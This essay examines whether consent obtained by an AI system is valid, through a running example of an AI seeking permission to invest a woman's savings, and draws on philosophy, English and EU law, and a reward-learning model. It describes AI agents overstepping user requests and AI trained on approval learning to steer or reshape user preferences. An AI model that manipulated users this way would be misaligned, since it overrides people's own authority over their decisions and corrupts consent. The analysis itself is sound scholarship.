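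In *Choosing how to decide*, Abernethy (2026) defends this idea in detail for patients near the end of life. Imagine a patient who must choose between palliative care, assisted dying and a treatment that would prolong her life but has severe side effects, where no option is medically superior. Her clinician first explains the facts as neutrally as possible, then asks whether she wants only information or also help deciding. If she wants help, she can say whether the clinician may challenge her views, question her values or recommend a treatment. The clinician must aim to help her choose by her own values and must never deceive or coerce her.

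Abernethy concedes that such help can include nudges that bypass a patient's reasoning, but argues that the patient's choice makes them permissible. Hypnosis also bypasses reason, but a hypnotist doesn't wrong someone who has validly agreed to it. A surgical patient needn't approve each incision, and someone who lets a neighbour borrow a lawnmower at will needn't foresee every use of it.

The hypnosis analogy doesn't fully support Abernethy's argument. Someone who agrees to hypnosis to quit smoking has no grounds to complain about the trance. But if the hypnotist asks for her savings during it and she says yes, he gains no right to them. Consent to an influence can make the influence permissible without validating every later consent it produces. Abernethy's rule about the patient's own values solves much of this problem, because it ties the influence to the purpose she agreed to. Ines's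 AI would have to follow a similar rule even when her values counted against the plan.

Critics might say that patients will choose the clinician's help out of deference, without enough information, or for fear of worse care. Abernethy answers that the clinician must disclose these dangers and any conflict of interest, recommend neither style, promise that nobody will punish either choice, and let the patient switch at any time. Deference alone doesn't invalidate consent, since a surgeon may operate on a patient who agreed largely out of deference to doctors. Abernethy adds that a patient trying to please a busy clinician would probably ask for information only, since that takes less time. With Ines's AI the incentive is reversed, because permission to persuade her makes its task easier.

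### Who asked for the first agreement?

Suppose the AI asks, "May I try to persuade you about money?" and chooses the wording it predicts will get a yes. Her agreement to be persuaded is open to the same doubts as her agreement to the savings plan. An earlier agreement could validate it only if the AI hadn't shaped that one too. Otherwise the earlier agreement would need another before it, and so on without end.

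In the earlier model, an extra layer of consent may help little. Suppose that neither the plan nor the permission to persuade suits Ines, and that each wording of either request has an independent 10% chance of getting her agreement. With one wording for each request, she would agree to both only 1% of the time. If the AI can choose among 20 wordings for each request, she agrees to both 77% of the time, and a third layer would lower this only to 68%.

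Abernethy's proposal contains a way to stop an endless series of agreements, though Abernethy doesn't discuss that problem. If a clinician happens to mention one style first and the order sways the patient, Abernethy thinks the patient's consent still counts. It might not count if the clinician had used the order to steer her, which the proposal forbids. The series can therefore stop at a question that nobody has worded to get a particular answer. That requirement is itself a standard of legitimate influence, so second-order consent can't replace such a standard. Second-order consent may still make the standard easier to apply, because an auditor could check one short question more easily than years of conversation.

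Ines could also try to settle the matter by writing rules on the day she installs the AI, before it can influence her. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, and a second left the decisions to an automated reviewer. The third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

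In Yan's study, the group that set rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the agent was about to act. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, people had approved 133 when the agent asked. The three designs differed in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to the rules alone. The prompts described each action without recommending it, and an agent that could choose its wording might have got even more approvals.

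An early choice therefore stops the regress only if it settles how the AI must act. "Never ask me about the roof money" does this, but "ask me first" leaves the AI free to choose how to ask. The drawback of a firm rule is that Ines may write it before she knows what she will need. Her early choice may also be less independent than it seems if the AI's maker wrote the set-up screen.

Ines's daughter could ask her the first question instead. The daughter's wording will also favour one answer or the other, but if she has no stake in the answer and hasn't searched for persuasive wording, Ines again gets something like one fixed presentation. The benefit disappears if the AI briefs the daughter or picks which relative should ask.

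A right to withdraw can make up for a mistaken first agreement only if Ines notices the mistake. In the book experiment, most people who had kept their book stood by it after the researchers explained the steering. An AI that may talk her out of cancelling has also shaped her failure to cancel, so her silence adds little to the original yes. Withdrawal can also fail for technical reasons. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that when a user revokes consent partway through a task, another agent may carry on as if the consent still held, and companies may already have stored the user's data.

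Narrow limits look more promising. Ines might let the AI remind her about idle savings once a week, in the morning, and recommend funds only if it states the risk first. If that agreement turns out to be flawed, the AI hasn't gained much by it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends keeping such boundaries in place when an agent changes its plan. It is especially important that Ines bar the AI from asking to widen the agreement, because an AI that is allowed to persuade her could persuade her to allow more.

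### Acting on a yes that nobody gave

If an AI can predict Ines's answer, interrupting her might seem pointless. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a system that decides for users what data an agent may access, because agents need personal data more often than people can reasonably be expected to approve. They asked 205 people what an imagined assistant could share in various situations and trained a model to predict their choices. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% when it was confident. The design sensibly gives the language model that does the task no direct access to the predictor.

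Even a perfect prediction that Ines would say yes could supply only the evidence her yes would give, because she would not have exercised her authority. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks why consent that someone *would* have given seems to matter. For example, doctors feel entitled to give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion she needs because she would have agreed to it. But water that would have been there under other conditions doesn't quench anyone's thirst, so it is unclear why hypothetical consent should give permission.

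A second puzzle is that the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, and that seems a good enough reason to treat her without mentioning consent. Enoch replies by analogy with chemistry. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, but its solubility may still be the best explanation of what it does in a cell. Similarly, the patient might have agreed because she feared death, loved her family or wanted to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, so the fact that she would have agreed can itself help justify treating her.

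Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused treatment. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions, and the other is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the patient who is afraid of needles, who sees his fear as something to overcome. Treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because her refusal would have come from a commitment central to her life.

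Enoch separates two concerns within autonomy, *nonalienation* (being able to live by one's own deep commitments) and *sovereignty* (having the last say). Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation but never sovereignty. When Enoch's daughter keeps the salt from him for his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments. But the decision about his dinner is his, whatever he would have decided under other conditions. He also cites Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend a book if asked but would resent someone taking it without asking.

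The case of Ines's savings is like those of the salt and the book. She is awake, the AI can reach her, and the decision is hers, so the AI must not move her money merely because it knows she would agree. If she were unconscious in hospital and the roofer needed paying, she could not make the decision herself, and a good prediction of what she wanted would matter much more.

### Predicting for patients who can't answer

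Hospitals regularly face that situation and usually turn to relatives, who often guess wrong and find the responsibility distressing. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a computer program that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. As *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains, critics objected that such decisions should reflect the patient's own values rather than correlations with age or race. In reply, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on the patient's own writings and records.

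Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, answer the objections published since then. They report that other researchers' early prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, about as good as relatives or better. Some critics say a language model can't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that it could still find evidence for people to weigh, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. They would normally use it alongside relatives and doctors, and only for patients who have lost the capacity to decide.

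That restriction matters for Ines, since a tool for people who can't answer is no reason to stop asking people who can. Earp and colleagues also mention a suggestion that fits her case better. The predictor could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and approve while she is still competent. This would turn a prediction into a real decision, although she would be deciding on a draft in which the AI had already filled in its proposed answers.

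### Would she say yes?

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what Ines would say. Suppose two of the 20 presentations would get a yes from her and the other 18 would get a no. Then "Ines would consent" is neither true nor false until someone specifies how the AI asks, and an AI looking for permission could truthfully cite the two presentations that would get a yes.

In the model, taking the majority of Ines's answers is a very good test of whether the plan suits her. She would say yes to at least 11 of the 20 presentations more than 99% of the time if the plan was suitable, and less than once in a million times if it wasn't. But real answers won't be independent, and the result depends on which presentations are on the list. If Ines's two yeses both come from openings about lost interest, a designer could add 17 close variants that work equally well. She would then say yes to 19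 of 37 presentations, a majority, though nothing about her had changed.

Another idea is to ask what Ines would say if she were fully rational. Enoch suspects that questions of this kind are really about a person's reasons for consenting, which would make the consent itself irrelevant. The AI would then be acting on its own view of what Ines has reason to do. A rational Ines might also give different answers depending on how the question is worded. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes how defenders of nudging use framing effects to argue that people's answers are unreliable, and so to justify not asking them what they want. The paper denies that rationality generally requires treating logically equivalent descriptions alike.

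Preference predictors have this problem in two places, because wording can affect both the patient's answer and the model's prediction. Critics point out that even the politeness of a prompt can change what a language model predicts. Earp and colleagues accept this, but note that people are also sensitive to framing and that combining many prompts may make the predictions more consistent. That would be useful, but someone would still have to choose which conversation to simulate, such as one about survival or one about mortality. Relatives who guess what an unconscious patient would say also have to make that choice. The AI can at least ask Ines and get her actual answer.

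A predicted yes may also be the wrong kind, one that the person would give only under pressure. Enoch imagines an unconscious Christian Scientist who is as devout as any other but weak-willed. If he were awake and facing death, he would give in and ask for the blood. Enoch isn't sure what doctors should do, but suspects that both the man's faith and the answer he would have given carry some weight. If Ines's AI predicts that she would give in to its reminders on the tenth evening, that yes is similar, except that the AI itself would be applying the pressure.

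### Being glad afterwards

Suppose the AI invests the savings without valid consent, and two years later Ines says she doesn't mind. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that consent given after an act can sometimes make it permissible. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin had suggested something similar about parents, who restrict their children in ways the children may later welcome. Chwang thinks consenting afterwards means *not minding* the act, and so giving up the claim to compensation, rather than welcoming it. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river, unaware that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it, the owner can be glad and still demand compensation.

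Most philosophers have rejected the idea that later consent can justify an earlier act, partly because a later event seems unable to change whether the act was permissible. Chwang compares later consent to a bank loan, which a person can get today because of what he will repay in future. One way to explain this is that the loan officer is justified by a reasonable expectation of repayment. Someone who acts without prior consent might likewise rely on a reasonable expectation of later consent. That principle would be dangerous for an AI that can change people's values, because the AI could make its expectation reasonable by planning to bring the consent about.

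Chwang says that a brainwashed person's earlier opinion surely counts for more than the one the brainwasher gave her. This helps if Ines once had a firm view about delegation, but not in the case of children raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion. For them, Chwang says, we must work out which ways of causing consent are legitimate, a task he leaves to others. Later consent therefore depends on a standard of legitimate influence, and Chwang fairly points out that prior consent does too.

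Predicted agreement also does not easily override a refusal. Chwang discusses a Don Juan who ignores women's refusals because he expects them not to mind afterwards. Chwang accepts that this is still rape, and explains why with a special rule for sex, under which a refusal at the time usually outweighs consent at another time. But sovereignty seems to require a similar, if less strict, rule outside sex. Enoch's daughter can't justify keeping the salt from him by predicting that he will be glad of it next year.

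People can sincerely approve of a change in their values because they judge the change by the values it gave them. If the AI has made Ines care less about controlling her money, losing that control will matter less to her. Similarly, the host in Pettigrew's essay for the Blog of the APA could endorse his generosity on reflection, even though his family had punished him into it.

This makes her approval weak evidence. Suppose that 95% of people approve of a change that was good for them, and 90% approve of one that merely succeeded in changing them. An observer who first thought it 50% likely that the change was good for Ines would be only 51% confident after hearing her approve. Her disapproval would be stronger evidence. It would raise the chance that the change was bad for her to 67%, because she would be objecting despite whatever the AI had done to make her content.

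Ines's approval would deserve more weight if she learned exactly how the AI encouraged her to delegate, spent a few months managing her own money, and still preferred the new arrangement. It would also deserve more weight if she judged the arrangement by something the AI hasn't touched, such as whether there was enough cash for the roof. Even then, her approval wouldn't necessarily show that the AI was entitled to act. Enoch supposes that the Christian Scientist wakes up perfectly happy to have had the transfusion, and still thinks giving it was more troubling than treating the patient who was afraid of needles. Earp and colleagues add that a serious illness may change people so much that their answer after recovery isn't the one they would have given before.

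If Ines knows what the AI did, and it hasn't talked her into forgiving it, she can still give up any claim to compensation and validly agree to let it manage her savings from now on.

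## Can fixed rules and procedures do the work instead?

Whether people agree beforehand, are predicted to agree, or agree afterward, the validity of their agreement depends on a standard of legitimate influence, and philosophers disagree about what that standard is. A company that wants to release a household AI next month might settle for a short list of rules instead. Lawyers have long needed such rules, because judges have to decide cases whether or not philosophers agree.

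### Undue influence in English law

English courts can set aside a transaction if one person used *undue influence* to get another to agree to it. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), which decided eight appeals together. In seven, a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his business. When the bank tried to enforce the agreement, she said he had used undue influence to get her signature.

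Lord Nicholls, who gave the main opinion, said that influence is undue whenever the resulting consent "ought not fairly to be treated" as an expression of the person's free will. He thought it impossible to be more precise, because people gain and use influence in too many ways. The test is openly moral, since it depends on a judgment of fairness.

The law makes up for this vagueness with a rule about evidence. A person who alleges undue influence normally has to prove it, but she can usually shift the burden to the other party by showing that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction "calls for explanation" because ordinary motives don't readily account for it. The court will then infer undue influence unless the other party can explain the transaction satisfactorily. In some relationships, such as solicitor and client or doctor and patient, she doesn't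 have to prove that the other party had influence over her.

Even in those relationships, courts suspect a transaction only if it calls for explanation. Otherwise, as Lord Nicholls pointed out, they would have to suspect every Christmas present from a child to a parent. The worse the transaction is for the vulnerable person, the better the explanation has to be.

Ines's relationship with her AI fits the rule well. She trusts it with her bills and bank statements, and a nineteenth-century judge whom Lord Nicholls cites described these cases as ones where one party had a duty to advise the other or manage his property. In Ines's case, the other party would have to be the company behind the AI, since software can't be sued. The savings plan fits less clearly. Plenty of sensible people move idle savings into funds, so the plan may not call for explanation. It would be more suspicious if it included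 the roof money, or if the funds paid the AI's maker a commission. Without the shift in the burden of proof, Ines would have to prove that the AI had steered her, which would be difficult if she never noticed.

The company could answer her claim with evidence that she had taken independent advice, but this would not always be enough. Lord Nicholls warned that a person may fully understand what she is doing and still be acting under someone's influence. A court has to decide, without a rule to follow, whether the advice had "an emancipating effect".

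A bank that lends to a husband can't investigate the marriage, so the law gives it a procedure. According to Estates Gazette, the bank must ask the wife directly which solicitor she wants, and require the solicitor's written confirmation that she has had a full explanation. The bank has to insist on a fully independent solicitor only if it knows of facts that increase the risk of undue influence. Lord Bingham wanted such requirements to be "clear, simple and practically operable". He thought they would almost eliminate the risk that the husband had misled his wife, but only reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

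The same reasoning seems to apply to a fund company that gets Ines's permission through her AI. A procedure can make it reasonable for the company to rely on her signature, even though it doesn't guarantee that she signed freely. It gives the AI less justification for relying on her signature, because the AI is in the husband's position and knows how it got her to agree.

### What data protection law requires of a yes

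The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the most detailed conditions for consent that most companies have to meet. When a company relies on consent to use someone's personal data, the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person has to make a statement or take some clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count.

The company must also be able to prove that she consented. It has to ask in plain language, keep the request separate from other matters, and make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. An authority judging whether she consented freely must consider whether the company made a service depend on her agreeing to data use that the service doesn't need. The regulation's preamble adds that consent isn't free if she would suffer for refusing, and that a clear imbalance between her and the company counts against the consent being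 free.

Most of these conditions are easy to check. They would stop an AI from hiding its request in forty pages of terms, or from treating a week without a reply as a yes. But if a company picks whichever truthful, plain-language request it expects to work on Ines, an authority would have to decide whether her consent was still "freely given". The GDPR also covers only the use of her data, such as reading her bank statements, and not permission to move her money.

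### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act directly regulates ways of influencing people. Amendments in July 2026 left its two bans on manipulation unchanged, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The first, Article 5(1)(a), bans selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets all of the conditions below. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions, but the guidelines are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

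- **Technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The guidelines list misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that a person misses another, as a subliminal technique. That might cover an AI that puts the risk in the last line because Ines skims. They also give the example of a hidden system that reads shoppers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy, which is close to asking Ines just after a disappointing bank statement.
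- **Impaired decision.** The technique must aim at, or result in, "appreciably impairing" the person's ability to make an informed decision. A minor influence isn't enough, but accurate information can be if its presentation distorts the decision. Authorities usually consider the average member of the group that the system targets, and may consider one individual if the manipulation is highly personalised.
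- **A choice not otherwise made.** The person must take a decision that she would not have taken otherwise. The guidelines require a plausible causal link. In Ines's case, an authority would still have to choose which other presentation to compare with the one she got.
- **Significant harm.** The decision must cause significant harm to someone, or be reasonably likely to. Financial harm counts. The guidelines consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Losing the money for a roof might qualify, but losing a few hundred dollars probably would not.

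Under the guidelines, the ban can apply even if no human meant the system to manipulate anyone, because the system may have learned to do so from its training data or from human feedback. This is stricter than a test of intention and close to a test of whether the system was optimized for agreement. However, the guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider took appropriate precautions.

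The ban is a poor substitute for a test of valid consent because it requires significant harm. If the plan exposes Ines to only a modest loss, the ban doesn't apply, however the AI got her agreement. The guidelines even allow a chatbot to use subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, since this is unlikely to harm them significantly. Someone who thinks that consent protects a person's right to have the last say would still object to the chatbot. But a ban on a product has a different purpose from a rule about who has permission to do what. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission thinks the ban should be read narrowly because the penalties are so heavy.

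The guidelines also explain manipulation in terms of consent. They allow an app to use subliminal techniques to teach a language if it is open about this and its users freely agree. They add that a system is more likely to be engaging in lawful persuasion if it obtains free and informed consent where data protection law requires it. For Ines's AI this is circular, because we wanted to use a definition of manipulation to decide whether her consent was free.

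The second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires a distorted decision and significant harm, but it doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. It might apply if Ines were old and the AI took advantage of her failing memory, but it would not apply merely because the AI asked her when she was lonely after a friend's funeral. The guidelines exclude loneliness from this ban because anyone can experience it, though they say the first ban may cover its exploitation.

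The 2026 amendments added two new bans. One forbids AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent", and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that both took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban on intimate images makes whether an act is legal depend on consent, much as a consent rule for an AI would, but its text doesn't specify which kinds of persuasion make consent less than free.

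Enforcement has barely begun. National authorities are responsible for the bans on manipulation. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office and counted harmful manipulation among the systemic risks it would address (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). But the Act's first enforcement test is about incidents at AI labs, according to a Euronews headline, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). By early December 2026, no authority seemed to have announced a case under either manipulation ban, so we don't yet know how much steering counts as appreciable.

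### True news and sleeping pills

The AI Act doesn't apply in Britain, and it doesn't itself determine whether a manipulated person's contract is valid. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, argues that English and Italian contract law can deal with AI that deceives or coerces people, but not with AI that manipulates them without deception.

Faraoni imagines X, a 45-year-old father who sleeps badly, distrusts doctors, has never taken a pill and thinks going without sleep shows strength. A company that sells sleeping pills has bought or gathered his data lawfully, under privacy policies he accepted without reading. Its AI finds that he tends to buy things when his baby's safety is at stake. It shows him true news stories about babies injured in accidents, some involving parents who had slept too little, along with clips of people who feel stronger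 after taking a pill and sleeping well.

X's smartwatch records that he has slept three hours a night for several days, and he posts that he is about to take the baby on a long drive. The AI then sends him an advertisement with the message that a man has to be strong to protect his family. It links to a simple website in blue, his father's favourite colour, with relaxing music and his payment details already filled in, and he buys the pills.

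The news was true and nobody threatened X. Faraoni thinks the doctrine of undue influence would not help him either. X never noticed the AI, so he had no relationship of trust with it. Courts have also so far found such relationships only between humans. Buying a packet of pills at a fair price doesn't call for explanation either. English courts can set aside some grossly unfair bargains as unconscionable, but this one wasn't unfair. Even independent advice might not help, because the AI's influence on X's instincts could be stronger than anything an adviser said.

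Faraoni traces the gap to the law's treatment of *motive*, the reason a person wants a contract. Courts look at what the parties appeared to agree, and generally ignore why. This works fairly well between people because a buyer can tell when a seller is trying to influence him. If a stranger in a market already knew about a customer's children and his difficulties with his father, the customer would be on his guard. An AI can learn all this without asking him anything. Faraoni therefore proposes that the law should consider a person's motive when an AI has identified and influenced it. The resulting contract would be "para-void", a new category between void and voidable.

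The argument is strongest for advertisers the customer never sees. Ines knows her AI is there and relies on it, so she could prove a relationship of trust more easily than X could. Her difficulty is that the savings plan looks ordinary. Faraoni's proposal would help with this because, even if the plan's terms were fair, a court could ask how the AI got her to want it.

But even if motive were relevant, the court would still need a standard of legitimate influence to decide which motives to reject. X was about to drive his baby a long way on very little sleep, so the accident reports gave him a real reason to act, while the blue background and the appeal to manly strength did not. The court couldn't reject every instinctive decision, because people make many ordinary choices that way, including most of their grocery purchases.

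### Six procedures for one request

None of these laws clearly stops the AI from choosing the words that will get Ines to consent, so the AI's maker might adopt its own procedure. The earlier model, with its 20 presentations and perfect prediction, allows a rough comparison.

| What counts as permission | Suitable plans that pass | Unsuitable plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Any yes that the AI gets without lies or threats | nearly 100% | 88% |
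| A yes to one fixed script at a fixed time | 80% | 10% |
| A yes to the script at the best of four times | 99.8% | 34% |
| A yes to the AI and then to someone else's fixed question, if everyone thinks afresh | 80% | 9% |
| The same, if half of people just repeat their first yes | 90% | 48% |
| A yes to each of three presentations | 51% | 0.1% |
| A yes to all 20 presentations | 1% | almost 0% |

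The probabilities are invented, so the exact figures mean little. The differences between the rows are more useful because they show what each procedure depends on.

**Banning only lies and threats** stops fraud and coercion and places almost no burden on an honest company, but it does very little to stop an AI from steering people's answers. Even this ban requires some judgement about when an incomplete list misleads. Any other procedure still needs the ban, because a script can contain a lie and a cooling-off period doesn't help someone who still believes one.

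A fixed script stops the AI from tailoring its words to Ines, but it must also set when the AI asks. In the model, an AI that can't change a word but can choose among four moments to ask gets more than three times as many unsuitable plans approved. The script must also limit how often the AI may ask, or the AI could read it to her every evening.

However, a script written for everyone can't mention Ines's roof. The designer could leave a blank for "important facts about this customer", but then the AI would decide what goes in it. Ines will also have questions, and the AI can steer her in its answers. A different system, with no stake in the plan, could fill in the blank and answer her questions instead.

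A script can be slanted too. A company could test fifty versions on its customers and keep the one that gets the most agreement. This would be less precise than tailoring, because one script has to work on everybody, but it could still favour unsuitable plans. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the script is fair, but they can do it once, before anyone knows which customer will hear it. A regulator can read and argue about one page of text much more easily than it can review a million private conversations.

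**A separate adviser** can notice what the AI left out, so this procedure protects Ines from omissions better than a script does. The adviser should speak to her before the AI makes its case, because the procedure works much less well afterwards. The book experiment suggests that learning about the steering later often doesn't undo it. If Ines has already agreed to the plan, she may also repeat to the adviser what she told the AI. When half of people do this in the model, nearly half of the unsuitable plans pass.

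Nobody would pay a solicitor to review every transfer an AI proposes. A second AI would be cheap, but it might come from the same company, or run on the same model and miss the same problems. An adviser's independence depends on who pays it, who chose it and where it gets its information. If the household AI writes the summary that the adviser reads, Ines gets a second opinion based only on that AI's version of the facts. An adviser can also be biased towards recommending refusal, for example if clients sue over bad investments but never over missed ones.

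**A cooling-off period** works best against influences that fade, such as tiredness, a bad mood or a sense of urgency. It doesn't supply an omitted fact or undo a preference that the AI spent a year building up. The AI would also have to avoid discussing its proposal during the wait, or it could use the time to strengthen its case.

The cooling-off period should come before the AI acts. EU consumer law gives people 14 days to withdraw from many contracts they make at a distance, but not from purchases of units in investment funds, because buyers could wait to see whether the price fell and make the seller bear the loss. If Ines changed her mind after the purchase, she would have to sell at whatever the fund was then worth. A delay before the purchase avoids this problem. Requiring a second yes at the end of the delay is also better than treating her silence as one, since she may have forgotten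 about the pending purchase.

If the funds earn 4 percentage points more a year than her account does, waiting a week to move $20,000 of her savings costs her only about $15. But a week is far too long to wait for an emergency plumber. Somebody has to decide how long the wait should be for each kind of request, and what the AI may say during it.

**Counting a yes only if the person would say yes under every fair presentation** seems to be a purely factual test, and it is the hardest one for an AI to get around. But when all 20 presentations are used, it rejects nearly every suitable plan. It would reject fewer if people's answers were more stable. If half of people gave the same answer to every presentation and the rest behaved as before, 41% of suitable plans and 5% of unsuitable ones would pass.

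Asking Ines all 20 versions of the question wouldn't work, because the first few would affect her answers to the rest. The AI would have to predict most of her replies, and predicting that she would agree would help its task. The test also depends heavily on which versions count as "fair". "Would you like to gamble with your roof money?" contains no false statement, but if it is on the list, hardly anyone will pass. If we exclude it as slanted, we are applying the standard that the test was supposed to replace.

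Another objection is that Ines is entitled to make up her mind for trivial reasons. If the test decided whether she could give permission at all, an indecisive person could never let anyone invest her money. The test seems better as a warning. If the AI expects her answer to change with the wording, it has a reason to slow down and bring in the adviser. A simpler version would have Ines read only the best honest case for the plan and the best honest case against it before deciding. Someone other than the AI would have to write the case against.

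**Honouring every refusal but doubting agreement** is already part of several of these laws. Courts examining undue influence look at transactions people agreed to, and nobody has to justify turning one down. The GDPR requires a clear action for a yes and treats silence as a no. Agreement gets more scrutiny because an invalid yes lets someone do things to Ines that would be wrong without her consent, whereas a badly made refusal leaves her rights as they were.

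This rule stops the AI from treating a refusal, but not an agreement, as a reason to doubt Ines's competence. It also needs to set how long a refusal lasts. If she has an independent 10% chance of agreeing each evening, an AI that may ask every evening has a 65% chance of getting a yes within ten days. A better rule would let the AI raise the plan again only after a long interval or a real change in her circumstances, but let Ines return to it whenever she liked.

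She loses some good plans this way, and sometimes refusing is the dangerous choice. Suppose the AI sees a thief emptying her account and asks whether it may freeze the account. If she is confused and says no, and the AI honours her answer, she could lose all the money in it. She could authorise the AI in advance to freeze the account for a day, which would protect her money without letting the AI spend it.

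The rule must also depend on what the answer permits, because the AI can choose what "yes" and "no" mean. If the AI already manages her savings and asks, "Shall I stop?", a "no" leaves it in control and deserves as much doubt as any other agreement. In other cases, it is unclear what leaving her alone would mean. If her bank closes her account, her savings have to go somewhere, and the rule will favor whichever option the designer makes the default.

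### How much procedure a small permission needs

Suppose the AI needs Ines's consent to move $50 between two of her own accounts. A short fixed question, a ban on lies, a one-tap way to reverse the transfer and a rule that her refusal ends the matter seem good enough here. Some unsuitable requests would get through, but she would soon see the result and could easily undo it. Using a separate adviser would take more of her time than fixing the mistakes.

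Permission to read her calendar is less reversible, though it looks just as minor. Withdrawing it stops the AI from reading any more but doesn't erase data a company has already copied. For information, it helps to restrict what the AI can see and keep from the start, rather than rely on her right to withdraw.

Small permissions also add up. An AI that may move up to $50 at a time without further checks could move $18,250 in a year by doing so once a day. The Commission's guidelines address a similar problem by treating short-lived, reversible effects as less serious unless they happen often. A limit should therefore apply to the monthly or yearly total, and the AI shouldn't be able to use the simple procedure to ask for a higher limit.

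It would be reasonable to require more for the savings plan. An adviser whom the AI neither chose nor briefed could speak to Ines first, and the AI could then make its request from a script. A week later, she could confirm her permission or let it lapse. Someone still has to decide which permissions need these steps, and a single dollar threshold won't suit everyone. A $50 transfer isn't small for a person who has $80 left at the end of the month, and if it makes her rent payment bounce, reversing it the next day won't undo the harm.

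## Can an AI be built to ask without steering the answer?

Scripts, advisers and waiting periods restrain an AI that still does better when Ines says yes. An AI with no reason to steer her would be safer, but common training methods can give an AI such a reason even if nobody intends it.

### Why approval is a risky score

Developers train assistants partly on people's reactions, such as which of two replies someone prefers or whether a user clicks a thumbs-up. Suppose the company behind Ines's AI gives it a point whenever she approves of what it has done. The AI can earn the same points by making better suggestions or by making her easier to please.

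Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The standard model of training an AI with rewards has states of the world, actions that change the state, and a single reward function R that scores each step. The AI learns to maximize the total score. Carroll and colleagues replace R with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's "cognitive state", meaning her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the AI. An action can change θ as well as the world, so someone has to decide which θ to use for scoring.

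In the simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100. But seeing it makes him a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores the next one at +100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his old self. The table gives the totals for three rounds, where an AI that does nothing scores zero.

| Which Bob does the scoring | Total for three rounds of conspiracy theories | What the AI learns to do |
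|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | Convert him |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 | Convert him |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 | Leave him alone |

The first row is close to how some recommender systems learn from clicks. The second resembles how chatbots are usually trained, with people judging replies after reading them. Under that rule, converting Bob is worthwhile even if there is only one round.

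Scoring by Bob's original preferences protects him here, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned what he wanted, the AI would keep him one and reverse any change of mind. Original preferences can even give an AI a reason to change someone. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

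The numbers don't show whether an influence is bad. The same numbers could describe a boy who hates his first piano lesson and then comes to love playing, and many people would want his lessons to continue. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, which looks quite different when they change the story but keep the mathematics.

A developer could instead shorten the period over which the AI adds up its score. Suppose that encouraging Ines to delegate annoys her at first, which loses the AI six approvals, but she then approves two more requests a month than before. An AI that counts only the next two months ends up two approvals behind, while one that counts a year gains 18. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a permanent influence that raises the average score above anything the AI could get without it is always worthwhile for the AI over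 a long enough period.

Shortening the period wouldn't stop the AI from asking Ines late at night, because that tactic works immediately. A shorter period can also make matters worse. Clickbait, for example, gets attention immediately but loses people's trust later, and a system that looks only one step ahead doesn't take that loss into account.

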